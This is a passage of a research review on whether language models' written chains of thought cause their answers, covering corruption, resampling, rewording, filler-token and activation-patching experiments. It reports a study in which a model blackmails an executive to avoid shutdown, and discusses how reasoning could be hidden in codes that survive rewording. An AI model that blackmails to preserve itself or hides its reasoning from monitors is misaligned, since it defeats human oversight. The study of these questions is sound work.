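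The placeholder itself caused problems in other models. One version, a statement that the model would verify the computation, led Qwen 2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers. With a more neutral sentence, the same model's accuracy on uncorrupted solutions still fell from 61% to 27%. Garcia therefore also looked at the 76 problems the model got right in both formats. On these, corrupting the ending lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line in place and by 10.5 points without it. Selecting problems after seeing the results is not ideal, but the contrast is large and agrees with the result for the smaller model.

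In a more direct test, Garcia kept every step correct and changed only the final statement of the answer, so a model that works from the steps should still get the problem right.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Right, correct last line (%) | Right, wrong last line (%) | Followed the wrong line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 3 | 97 | 28 | 63 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4 | 33 | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 | 99 | 0 | 100 |
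| Mistral-7B | 7 | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 7 | 99 | 2 | 98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 85 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 32 | 96 | 94 | 1 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some of the smaller models received a more forceful wrong line. With the plainer wording, Qwen 2.5 models followed the wrong line 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion, though the last figure comes from one model and 100 problems. Today's leading models are probably well past the size at which this problem is severe, but researchers still run many of these experiments on small models.

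The smaller models could use the steps when there was no answer line. On one set of problems, Qwen 2.5-3B got 58% right from the steps alone, against 6% from the question alone. But when a forceful wrong line followed the steps, it gave the wrong answer 87% of the time. Correct steps offered some protection against a wrong last line. The same model was right 40% of the time with a wrong last line and correct steps, but only 2% of the time if the steps were corrupted too. When the last line was correct, corrupting the steps lowered accuracy only from 100% to 95%.

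The position of the line mattered as well as its content. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a heading above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time, compared with 59% when it came last. The effect does not depend on the steps being someone else's, since Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line 69% of the time after steps it had written itself.

A model that copies the last line may still have reasoned its way to it. The same paper's forced answers, described earlier, were seldom correct after the first step, so small Qwen models did seem to work towards their answers as they wrote. Boghossian's mathematician can read a theorem off the last line of a long proof, and her belief still rests on the proof. Whether an answer rests on reasoning depends on how the last line was produced. In an ordinary run, the model writes that line after its own steps, and the steps may well produce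 it. In Garcia's test, the experimenter supplies the line, so it doesn't come from the model's steps. The test shows how a model takes an answer from a finished text, which is a different transition from the one that produced the text.

Garcia presents part of this work as a re-analysis of Lanham and colleagues' corruption protocol. But Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the mistake, including the answer line, so an early mistake could change that line. Garcia's criticism applies to their tests mainly where the mistake fell in the final sentence, but it applies fully to tests that leave the later steps unchanged.

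On 60 artificial problems whose endings didn't restate the answer, corrupting the first third of the steps lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%. Garcia treats this as further evidence that sensitivity to errors depends on where the answer text is. But the opening steps didn't contain the answer. They contained quantities that later steps referred to by name, so the model couldn't find the correct values anywhere else in the chain. Both results are better described as sensitivity to errors in information that later steps don't repeat. In GSM8K that information is the answer line, and in the artificial problems it is the premises. This last result is good evidence that answers can depend on stated premises.

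Garcia proposes three controls for future corruption tests:

- Ask the question with no chain, and go on only if the chain makes the model significantly more accurate. Otherwise the model may be answering from the question.
- Record where the chains state their answers. If they always do so in the same place, remove the answer line and repeat the test.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all the results. A test at one position can't distinguish sensitivity to a stated answer from sensitivity to the computation.

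The controls are easy to run and would prevent some bad inferences. The first is stricter than the causal condition, because a model may use a chain on a question it could also have answered without one. None of them helps explain why an answer stays the same after an error is inserted, which is often the harder problem.

### Ignoring an error or repairing it

When a model gives the right answer despite a planted error, it may never have used the step containing the error, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* calls the first case "silent bypass" and the second "self-correction". If the error leads to a wrong answer, it calls this "error propagation". Yet it concludes from either kind of recovery that the written chain did not determine the answer.

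That conclusion is too strong when the model has repaired the error. Suppose the model reads the 20%, writes that the question gave 24%, and still answers D. The false step caused the correction, so the model did not ignore it. The correction also reveals little about the original run, in which the model had no error to correct and may have relied completely on the 24%.

Yee and colleagues studied these recoveries in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They changed a number in a correct solution to a word problem, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They then read the continuations and separated recoveries that mentioned the error from those that didn't. In one problem, a farm produced 5 tons of grapes per acre, and the researchers changed the 5 to a 7 in the solution. The model then multiplied 10 acres by 5 tons and reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

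All three models recovered more often when Yee and colleagues added 101 to a number than when they added 1. GPT-4 also recovered most often from errors in numbers that had appeared correctly earlier in the text, less often from errors in newly calculated numbers, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. The chance of recovery therefore depended on how much evidence the text contained of a mistake and of the right value. If the models had been ignoring the altered numbers, the size of the error would have made no difference, so at least some of the unchanged answers came from models that had responded to the error.

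The choice of error affects the measured dependence. If 24% is changed to 20%, the model can easily repair the error because the right figure is in the question. Changing the product from 7.2% to 8.2% is harder to repair, since the model has to multiply again. An experimenter who uses only easily repaired errors will find less dependence, even if the model relies on both steps equally when they are correct.

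A model could also recover by discarding the steps and solving the problem again from the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tries to limit this by having the model continue directly from the error, since asking for an answer in a new turn encourages it to start over. But a model that continues can still go back to the question. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stronger test, which removes the question and leaves only the corrupted reasoning. Models still reached some correct final answers, especially larger models. They may have reconstructed the problem from the chain, which usually repeats much of the question, but they had to use the chain to do that.

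Repair is especially a problem for tests that use well-known facts. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of an agent's first step and had it rewrite the rest. The answer stayed essentially the same in 96% of science cases and 92% of general-knowledge cases, compared with 20% in mathematics. Khanzadeh concludes that the factual chains are mostly theatre, but also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to its usual view. In one case the planted step denied that humans are warming the climate. A person who found that sentence in their own notes would probably cross it out, which would not show that they never reason about the climate. The paper is also unclear about whether its results come from 500 queries or 30 traces, so the percentages deserve little weight.

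Repair also complicates any ranking of models by how often errors change their answers. A model that carries every planted error through to the end gets the highest possible score for dependence, while a model that checks its work scores lower, even though it is the better reasoner by most ordinary standards.

### Resampling steps from the model itself

Planted errors are usually text that the model would not have written. The model may ignore such a sentence for that reason, in which case the test underestimates how much the model's own sentences affect its answer. Unfamiliar text can also disrupt the reasoning even when it contains no error. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) applied seven kinds of edit to models' own chains of thought and found that changes of style, as well as errors, could impair recovery.

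One remedy is to have the model write the altered step. The experimenter goes back to the start of a step, has the model write many continuations, and selects those in which the new step differs in the desired way. Selecting a step introduces no more confounding than inserting one by hand, since the model's later output depends only on the preceding text.

*Thought Branches* compares the two approaches in a blackmail scenario. The model, acting as an email assistant at a fictional company, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The researchers inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the model's chain of thought. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences the model had produced at that point in the chain had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the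 blackmail.

The objection is weaker in mathematics. When the researchers repeated the comparison on competition problems, 9% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 32% of resampled ones. *Thought Branches* suggests that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Most corruption tests use mathematics, so their planted errors may be less misleading than the blackmail results imply. But the inserted sentences mostly expressed doubts and questions, and a false number could have a different effect.

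Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to measure how much each sentence mattered. They took a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence *Sᵢ* in a trace, they generated 100 continuations that included it and 100 that started just before it. From the second group they kept those whose replacement sentence, *Tᵢ*, differed in meaning. The sentence's importance is

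importance(*Sᵢ*) = *D*[P(*A* | *Tᵢ*) ‖ P(*A* | *Sᵢ*)],

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the replacement makes no difference to the distribution of final answers. Because the model rewrites everything that follows, this is a total effect.

Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were the most important, and calculations were less so. Forced answers had given the opposite ranking, with calculations producing the largest shifts. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five 6s, which gives 20, but the first 6 needs only three, so the answer is 19. Its chance of success rose sharply at the thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal. Once it had chosen that method, it was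 likely to carry out the calculations that gave 19.

This finding is useful for understanding what steers a model, but it doesn't identify the model's reasons. The decision to convert to decimal helped cause the answer, but it doesn't support 19 rather than 20. The calculation does, and it is presumably what the model based its answer on, if it based it on anything. Even when a calculation scores low because the model would have reached the same result in a slightly different sentence, the answer may still rest on it. High importance in this sense is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a sentence to be a premise.

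*Thought Branches* addresses part of this problem by resampling repeatedly until the content of a sentence stays out of the chain. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003), while removing planning sentences changed it more. The simpler measure, which allowed the content to return, had shown little difference between sentence types.

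The selection method partly produces the planning result. To measure the effect of removing a plan to threaten the executive, the researchers selected chains in which no similar sentence appeared later. A chain without such a plan is unlikely to end in blackmail, whether or not the original sentence had any influence. This kind of selection would more likely inflate the self-preservation figure than reduce it, so the near-zero result there is more convincing. It suggests that the model's stated reason made almost no difference to what it did. However, the emails about the shutdown were in the prompt in every run, so the model could have acted to prevent the shutdown without writing that it wanted to survive.

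## Changing the wording or removing the content

Cutting or corrupting the steps can show that the text affects the answer, but not which feature of the text does so. The causal condition concerns accepting premises, and a premise is the meaning of a sentence, regardless of wording. Someone who concludes that the streets are wet because "it rained last night" would have concluded the same from "there was rain overnight", but not from a row of dots. If a model reaches its answer through the content of its steps, rewording the steps should leave the answer unchanged, and removing their content should make it less likely.

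Write *S*ʳ for a reworded version of the steps and *S*° for a text of the same length that has nothing to do with the question. The answer *a* depends on the content of *S* if

P(*a* | *Q*, do(*S*ʳ)) ≈ P(*a* | *Q*, do(*S*)) > P(*a* | *Q*, do(*S*°)).

If the answer stays the same when the steps are reworded, that counts in favour of reasoning, whereas in the corruption test an unchanged answer counts against it. This evidence is weak by itself, because a model that ignores its steps will also give the same answer. The second comparison, in which the content of the steps is removed, is needed to rule this out.

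### Rewording the model's own steps

Lanham and colleagues used a separate model to reword the first sentence of each chain, then the first two, and so on. This model had not seen the question, so it couldn't add a hint. The original model then wrote the rest of the chain, including the ending, which usually states the answer.

Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost every task, however much of the chain they reworded. They concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to carry hidden information that made the chains useful. The evidence comes mainly from the algebra task, where the chains helped most. On the easiest science task, the chains added almost nothing, so there was little benefit for rewording to remove.

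The test also lets the model write the later sentences in its own way. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that occasional rewording can miss a hidden code. The model could do several steps in this code and then state the result in plain words, which the rewording would preserve. They suggest rewording the text after every step or every few steps, and letting the rewording model replace anything a human couldn't interpret. For example, it could swap an unexplained 20-digit number for a random one.

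Rewording reduces accuracy in some reasoning models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, researchers had another model rewrite the chain up to a chosen point, deleted the rest, and sampled eight continuations. The models usually still reached the right answer, but they wrote shorter chains and made more mistakes. The rewriting had removed many expressions of doubt. One original chain included "Hmm" and a question about whether there was a simpler way, while the reworded version went straight through the algebra.

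This loss of accuracy doesn't show that the answers depended on form, because a rewording that drops expressions of doubt also changes the content. "Maybe there's a simpler way" isn't a premise from which the answer follows, but it expresses doubt about the earlier steps, and a model that reads it may go back and check them. The researchers compared 100 of the rewritten chains with the originals to confirm that the meaning was the same, but such a comparison could easily miss the removal of a "hmm". A fairer test would reword the doubts instead of dropping them.

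### Training a model on reworded steps

The setup for rewording a chain while the model is still writing it can also lower accuracy. In a 2025 experiment with an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asking the model to put its thoughts in marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%, even without any rewording. A test of this kind therefore needs a baseline in which the model writes in blocks that the experimenter leaves unchanged.

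The main part of the experiment avoided the interruption by training a model on the reworded text. The experimenter had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematical problems, then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model to imitate the reworded chains and another to imitate the originals. The base model had learned to continue text but had not yet been trained to reason at length. If the original reasoning had relied on a code in its phrasing, the copy trained on the reworded chains should have done worse.

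The two copies' accuracy on MATH differed by only about 1.4 percentage points, whereas writing a chain raised accuracy by more than 50 points. With 1,500 problems, each accuracy had a standard error of about one point, so the difference could be noise. Rewording the chains in separate pieces, which made their style less consistent, gave slightly worse results.

One reader objected that rewording might change the form of a code but preserve it. Suppose the original model always wrote an equation after a numbered list, and the rewording turned every numbered list into a bulleted one. The trained copy could then learn to write an equation after a bulleted list, so the link between form and content would survive. The reader thought this was more likely when the whole chain was reworded at once than in pieces.

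The experimenter replied that the rewording had made the style more uniform and had also varied it at random, both of which would break such links. If it broke at least a fifth of them, the experimenter argued, hidden codes could account for at most about five times the observed gap, or 7 points. That bound is rough because the one-fifth is a judgment from reading the examples, and the calculation assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the links broken. A code with some redundancy could lose a fifth of its links without losing accuracy. Rewording in pieces gave slightly worse results, as we would expect if the objection were right, but those chains had also skipped a filter that removed rewordings of very different length, which could also explain the difference.

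Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and much stronger model, includes a similar test. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that document, training on the original chains and training on reworded ones gave nearly the same accuracy in mathematics, about 86.4%.

Both experiments suggest that the ordinary content of the text is enough for a model to learn to solve the problems. They don't show that the original model got its answers from that content, because a different model learned from the reworded chains.

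A model's answers could be perfectly stable under rewording even if the model didn't use words in their ordinary sense or rely on the stated premises. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a small model trained to encode arbitrary strings of bits as English sentences, so that any paraphrase of a sentence decodes to the same bits. A larger model could store its internal values in those sentences and read them back later. Rewording the sentences wouldn't change its answers, even though the sentences had nothing to do with the problem. Sheffield and colleagues think a model would be unlikely to stumble on such a sophisticated scheme of secret meanings.

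### Replacing the steps with meaningless tokens

A longer text gives a model more positions at which to compute, whatever its content. To test whether this was why chains helped, Lanham and colleagues replaced each chain with "filler", a run of identical tokens, each a space followed by three dots. They increased the filler five tokens at a time, from none up to the length of the longest chain sampled for the question. Accuracy never rose, and on two tasks it fell slightly. The extra positions alone therefore did not explain why the steps helped that model.

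Work from 2024 showed that this was not a limit on what such models could do in principle. Small models could learn to compute over dots, but only with training designed for the task, as Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) recount in *Reading Between the Dots*. Newer large models can do so without that training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer mathematical problems immediately, with or without a passage of counting ("1 2 3 …") after the question. Counting raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. Dots and lorem ipsum (dummy Latin text) helped about as much.

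In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found that the gains varied a good deal with the model, the task and the kind of filler. Selected results from the three studies illustrate the range.

| Model | Task | Without filler (%) | With filler (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31 | 61 | Brauer and colleagues |
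| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18 | 36 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 72 | 82 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 71 | 78 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 35 | 33 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nested arithmetic | 43 | 57 | Greenblatt |
| GPT-4.1 | Nested arithmetic | 16 | 14 | Greenblatt |
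| Gemini 3 Pro | Nested arithmetic | 53 | 32 | Greenblatt |

Some of the drops in accuracy may have little to do with arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues found that lists of animals or colours could reduce one Qwen model's accuracy on multiplication almost to zero, and that these drops coincided with the model writing at length instead of using the short answer format.

Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 got about 91% of the same competition problems right when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. By a rough comparison, filler improved accuracy about an eighth as much as this reasoning did, and lengthening the filler to a count of 3,000 didn't help further.

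The architecture of these models suggests why. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and a layer can use results from earlier positions only if lower layers computed them. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, but doesn't increase the number of dependent steps it can do in sequence. When the model writes "7.2%", a result from the last layer goes back in at the first layer as a token, and the model can build on it. This is part of why written content is useful.

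Brauer and colleagues give the best evidence that models use filler for computation about the question. Filler helped when it came after the question but not when it came before, when the model couldn't yet know what to compute. When the question required adding two numbers the model had to recall, the researchers could read both numbers from its internal values at the filler dots, and the total from its values just before the answer. Kimi K2.5 could also write meaningless filler as its own chain of thought when the researchers showed it examples and told it not to reason in words. When it complied and counted through 25 tokens, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 29% to 46%.

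Filler can also improve accuracy without supporting hidden work on the problem. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from attending to any of the preceding text, and accuracy still improved. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or moved the answer to a more favourable position. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time (2025)* reports gains of up to 12.4 points on general-knowledge and science questions, mostly larger in smaller models, and such effects could account for some of those gains.

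In all these cases the answer can depend counterfactually on the filler. Without the dots, DeepSeek V3 would have got some of its equations wrong. But the dots have no content that the model could accept as a premise. If the model reasoned to the answer, it did so from the question and from values it computed internally, and the dots only gave it room for that computation. An answer's dependence on a piece of text therefore does not make the text part of the reasoning, even when the text helps the model get the right answer.

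### Separating content, wording and length

The steps in an ordinary chain might look like premises but help in the same way as dots. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) uses three scores to check for this. "Necessity" compares the probability of the original answer with and without the chain. "Paraphrasability" compares it before and after the chain is reworded. "Substantivity" compares it before and after the chain is replaced with an equally long one from an unrelated task, such as a calculation with dates in place of one about patterns of binary digits.

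If *p*₁ is the probability of the answer after the original chain and *p*₂ its probability after the change, the necessity and substantivity scores are both

(log *p*₁ − log *p*₂) / −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂).

A score of zero means the change made no difference, and a score near 1 means the answer became far less likely. The paraphrasability score reverses the sign, so a model that relies on its exact wording gets a negative score. Liu and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to have known faults, including one that wrote its steps in a fixed code and one that wrote reasoning about a different problem before answering. They report that they could tell the faulty versions apart by their scores.

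The formula can give a small drop in probability a higher score than a large one. If a change lowers the answer's probability from 99.9% to 99%, the score is about 0.82, but if it lowers it from 50% to 25%, the score is only 0.33. A confident model can therefore appear to need the content of its steps even when removing it barely changes the answer's probability, so the raw probabilities are worth reporting as well. A good paraphrasability score is also hard to interpret if the reworded chain still states the answer. Substituting an unrelated chain may mislead the model as well as remove the content, whereas dots are less likely to mislead it.

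Truncation tests remove content and room for computation together, so it would be useful to also test replacing a single step with filler of the same length. Suppose that deleting the first two Huhulian sentences, which only restate the question's figures, made a model less likely to answer D. The model might have used them as premises for the multiplication, or they might just have given it more positions at which to work. If replacing them with dots restored the answer, the second explanation would be more likely.

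However, restating a question can improve accuracy more than adding dots does. Greenblatt found that repeating the problem helped Opus 4.5 about as much as filler did. But with GPT-5.2, ten copies of an arithmetic problem raised accuracy from 25% to 33%, while filler made no clear difference. GPT-5.2 benefited from the content of the repeated text, even though the repetition added no new premises.

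## Changing the model's internal record of a step

When an experimenter edits a name or number in a written step and the answer changes, the answer depended on that text. But the edited transcript may now contradict the question. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, object that a changed answer may show only that the model re-read the edited transcript, not that it had carried the step's content forward. Their test changes the values the model computed for the words, without changing the words themselves.

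### How activation patching works

Later tokens get information about earlier ones only through the internal values that the model's layers compute. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes components that use "Step 4" in the text to produce "Step 5".

In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on one input and saves its internal values at a chosen token and layer. The experimenter then runs the model on a second input, replaces the values at the matching token and layer with the saved ones, and lets the model continue. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the common version, in which the saved values come from a run that gave the right answer and the experimenter tests whether they restore that answer in a run that failed.

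Suppose a second version of the Huhulian question gives 52% instead of 24%. The model should calculate 52% of 30%, get 15.6% and answer E. The experimenter saves the model's internal values at the point where it writes "52%" and uses them to replace those at "24%" in the original run. The original text still reads 24% in both the question and the step. If the model now writes 15.6% and answers E, it took the 52% from its internal record of the step.

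### Switching to a predicted answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used lookup problems built from invented names, so the model couldn't have learned any answers in training. Each prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y", where r is a relation. The question gives a starting name and two to six relations to follow in order. Each relation is one *hop*. The model must write the name it reaches at each hop, then the answer.

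For every hop, the researchers made a counterfactual prompt in which one fact led to a different name. The original prompt contained the facts needed to continue from that name, so the researchers knew in advance which answer should follow. They ran the model on the counterfactual prompt, saved its internal values where it stated the different name, and patched them into the original run at the same step. The model then wrote the remaining steps itself, so the experiment measures a total effect.

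The main results are for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters and 36 layers.

| Intervention | Gave the predicted answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Changing the name in the text | 88.2 |
| Patching the fact in the prompt | 83 |
| Patching the stated step at layer 4 | 78.3 |
| Patching the stated step at layer 8 | 76.9 |
| Patching the same values in at a random position | 11.3 |
| Patching after the model has answered | 0 |

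The *predicted-answer criterion* counts a patch as successful only if the model switches to the answer that follows from the altered step. This is stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy. Values from another run can disturb the model and cause errors for reasons unrelated to the step's content, but a disturbed model would rarely arrive at the predicted name by accident. The switch also shows that the later steps continued from the new name as the facts required. So in the lookup problems, the content of most stated steps helped to produce the answer.

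*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used the criterion before this experiment, scoring patches in arithmetic problems by whether the model switched to the other problem's correct answer.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer after 54.8% of patches. Its rate fell from 68% on two-hop problems to 30% on six-hop problems, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to show that a weaker model's steps become narration as problems get harder.

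A simpler explanation for part of the decline may be that the last step makes up a smaller share of longer problems. The counterfactuals appear to cover every hop, including the last, where the step already names the answer and the model only has to repeat it. That step is half of the steps in a two-hop problem but a sixth in a six-hop problem. The researchers also kept only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which left 120 of 250 for the smaller model, so its six-hop figure may rest on few problems. Neither point explains why the larger model showed no decline, but two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

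### Why the text edits scored higher

Text editing and patching agreed in about 85% of the matched cases. In 111 cases only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 cases only the patch did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often steps matter, by 11.4 percentage points overall and by 20.2 points on two-hop problems.

The gap may instead arise because patching understates how much the answer depends on the step. Changing a name in the text changes its internal values at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves earlier layers unchanged. Later tokens can still receive the original name from those layers, so the patched run contains traces of both names. An answer that depended entirely on the step could therefore stay the same after the patch. The results by layer fit this explanation. The patch's effect shrinks slightly between layers 4 and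 8 and is gone by layer 20, presumably because later tokens have already received the name's information from lower layers. Some patches were also incomplete because the two names had different numbers of tokens.

The interventions also differ in that the model can read an edited name in the text but not a patched one, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge. But it isn't clear that re-reading a visible step should count against the model any more than it does against Boghossian's mathematician. The text edit tests more directly whether the answer depends on the written step. The patch adds evidence about where in the model the step's content is when later steps use it.

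Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83% from patching the original fact as an upper limit, and say that patching the step reaches about 96% of it. From the figures in the table, the share is about 93%. Nor is 83% a real upper limit, since text edits reached 88.2%.

### What a switch or a failure to switch can hide

A patch carries everything the model has encoded at that place, so a switch to the predicted answer doesn't show which part caused it. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B problems in which it had to add or subtract two digits, write the result, and use it in a second sum. At the end of the first equation, before the model had written anything, Merin replaced all the internal values with those from a partner problem. The model then wrote the partner's result in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the part that encoded the last digit of the equation also gave 96%.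 Replacing the part that encoded the result, with the digit's contribution removed, gave 2%. The full patch had mostly passed on an input to the calculation, so its effect doesn't show that the model had already worked out the result.

This is less of a worry for the lookup problems, where a step contains only a name. It matters more when someone uses a patch to argue that a model had reached a conclusion before writing it.

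Merin also found values that were present but had no effect. When asked for the capital of the country that a given city is in, the model never writes the country's name. By layer 12, Merin could read the country from the values at the last token of the prompt with at least 92% accuracy. Yet swapping those values for another city's changed nothing until after layer 20, while swapping the values at the city's name changed the answer in over 80% of cases. Reading a value at some position is therefore not evidence that the answer depends on it there.

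The opposite error is also possible: a model may use an altered step but miss the predicted answer because it makes a mistake later. This happened in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), which used a predicted-answer test that edits text rather than internal values. In each of its tasks, a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer. In one, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric true or false and then adds up the points, so flipping an item implies a definite new score. The other tasks were checking claims through sub-questions, checking statements against a table, and predicting a program's output from a trace of its variables.

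Somov and colleagues measured how often answers from 12 models agreed with the models' own steps before the edit, and how often they agreed both before and after it. The second rate was lower by roughly 20 points on three of the four tasks and by 7 points on the table task. Most of the gaps fell below 3 points when the models could pass the steps to a program that applied the rule, so much of the original gap came from trouble applying the rule. But passing the steps to a program mostly requires copying them, so this result doesn't show that the models would base their own answers on the steps.

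On the program task, difficulty with the rule is a less likely explanation. The largest model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, gave answers that agreed with its own trace 74% of the time before the edit, but its answers agreed with the trace both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. Somov and colleagues think capable models ignore the trace and work out the output from the program itself. As with planted errors, though, a model may have used its own trace and rejected only the altered one. On the lookup task, by contrast, the larger model followed altered steps more often.

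Models also followed edits that spoiled a correct set of steps more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. Somov and colleagues interpret this as an asymmetry in how models use their steps. But they could make corrections only where the model had gone wrong, and the questions in those cases were probably harder.

### Measuring lost probability instead

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patched without a predicted answer. They ran each model on a prompt with reasoning steps and on one without, and copied values from the second run into the positions of the steps in the first. They then measured the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer, Δ_steps, and the fall after patching the same number of random positions outside the steps, Δ_other. Apart from adjustments for very small values, their index is

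max(0, Δ_steps − Δ_other) / (Δ_steps + Δ_other).

On a set of yes/no questions, Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000 at every layer, and Qwen3-1.7B averaged 0.0555. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call scores near zero "bypass regimes", in which a model writes plausible steps but relies on them very little. The Qwen3-4B score seems to directly contradict the 76.9% that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found for the same model.

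Differences in the studies' methods explain most of the conflict. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used 20 prompts whose "steps" were facts and sub-questions supplied with the dataset, so the result doesn't concern steps that Qwen3-4B wrote. The index also subtracts the effect of patching other positions, which include the question. If patching the steps lowers the log-probability by 0.5 and patching the other positions lowers it by 0.6, the index is zero, even though the steps had an effect. The causal condition doesn't require an answer to depend more on the steps than on the question.

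Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low score at one layer doesn't necessarily mean the model bypassed the steps, because it may already have moved their information to other positions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar warning about written addition. Transferring internal values between runs failed to support a simple account of how the model carries digits, but this did not show that the information was absent.

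The index varied much more on grade-school arithmetic. For DialoGPT-large, it ranged from 0 to 0.87 across 20 problems and tended to be higher for those that needed more calculation. This agrees with the textual tests, in which chains mattered most for mathematics.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal state at the end of one written step and measured how much its prediction of the answer shifted at each later step. In three models trained to write out arithmetic solutions, each step mainly influenced the next one, which suggests that early steps affect the answer mostly through later ones.

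### Moving a step into a run without steps

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, took the model's internal values at a single token of a chain and patched them into a run in which it had to answer the same arithmetic question without writing steps. Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the questions correctly without a chain and 84.6% with one. For 99.5% of questions, at least one patch led it to the right answer, including many questions where the chain had ended in a wrong answer.

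That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a typical question allowed around 3,000 patches and counted as a success if any one of them worked. Individual patches succeeded between 18% and 33% of the time, depending on the layer. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the values in successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% still produced the right answer. A fair comparison would also give random values around 3,000 tries per question.

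Many of the successful patches seem to have restarted the reasoning. After a patch, the model sometimes wrote out a full solution despite the instruction not to. It was right 62.5% of the time when it did this, and 10.8% of the time when it wrote only an answer. Patches from verbs worked about three times as often as patches from the numbers going into a calculation, and patches from the first quarter of the chain worked better than those from the last. If the patches had been passing on finished results, we would expect the opposite.

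Even a patch that passes on a result shows only that the values at that token are enough to produce the answer in a different run, not that the answer in the original run depended on them. The same limit applies to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), which extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas separately averaged the internal values whose patches had worked and those whose patches had failed. They then turned the model's state, just before it answered directly, toward the first average and away from the second. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with written chains. But they had used the correct answers to decide which patches worked, so each adjustment contained information about the right answer.

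### Removing what a step states from the model

A step may also express something the model would rely on whether or not it wrote the step down. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such content with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. They found the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after a chain, and removed these from the direct run.

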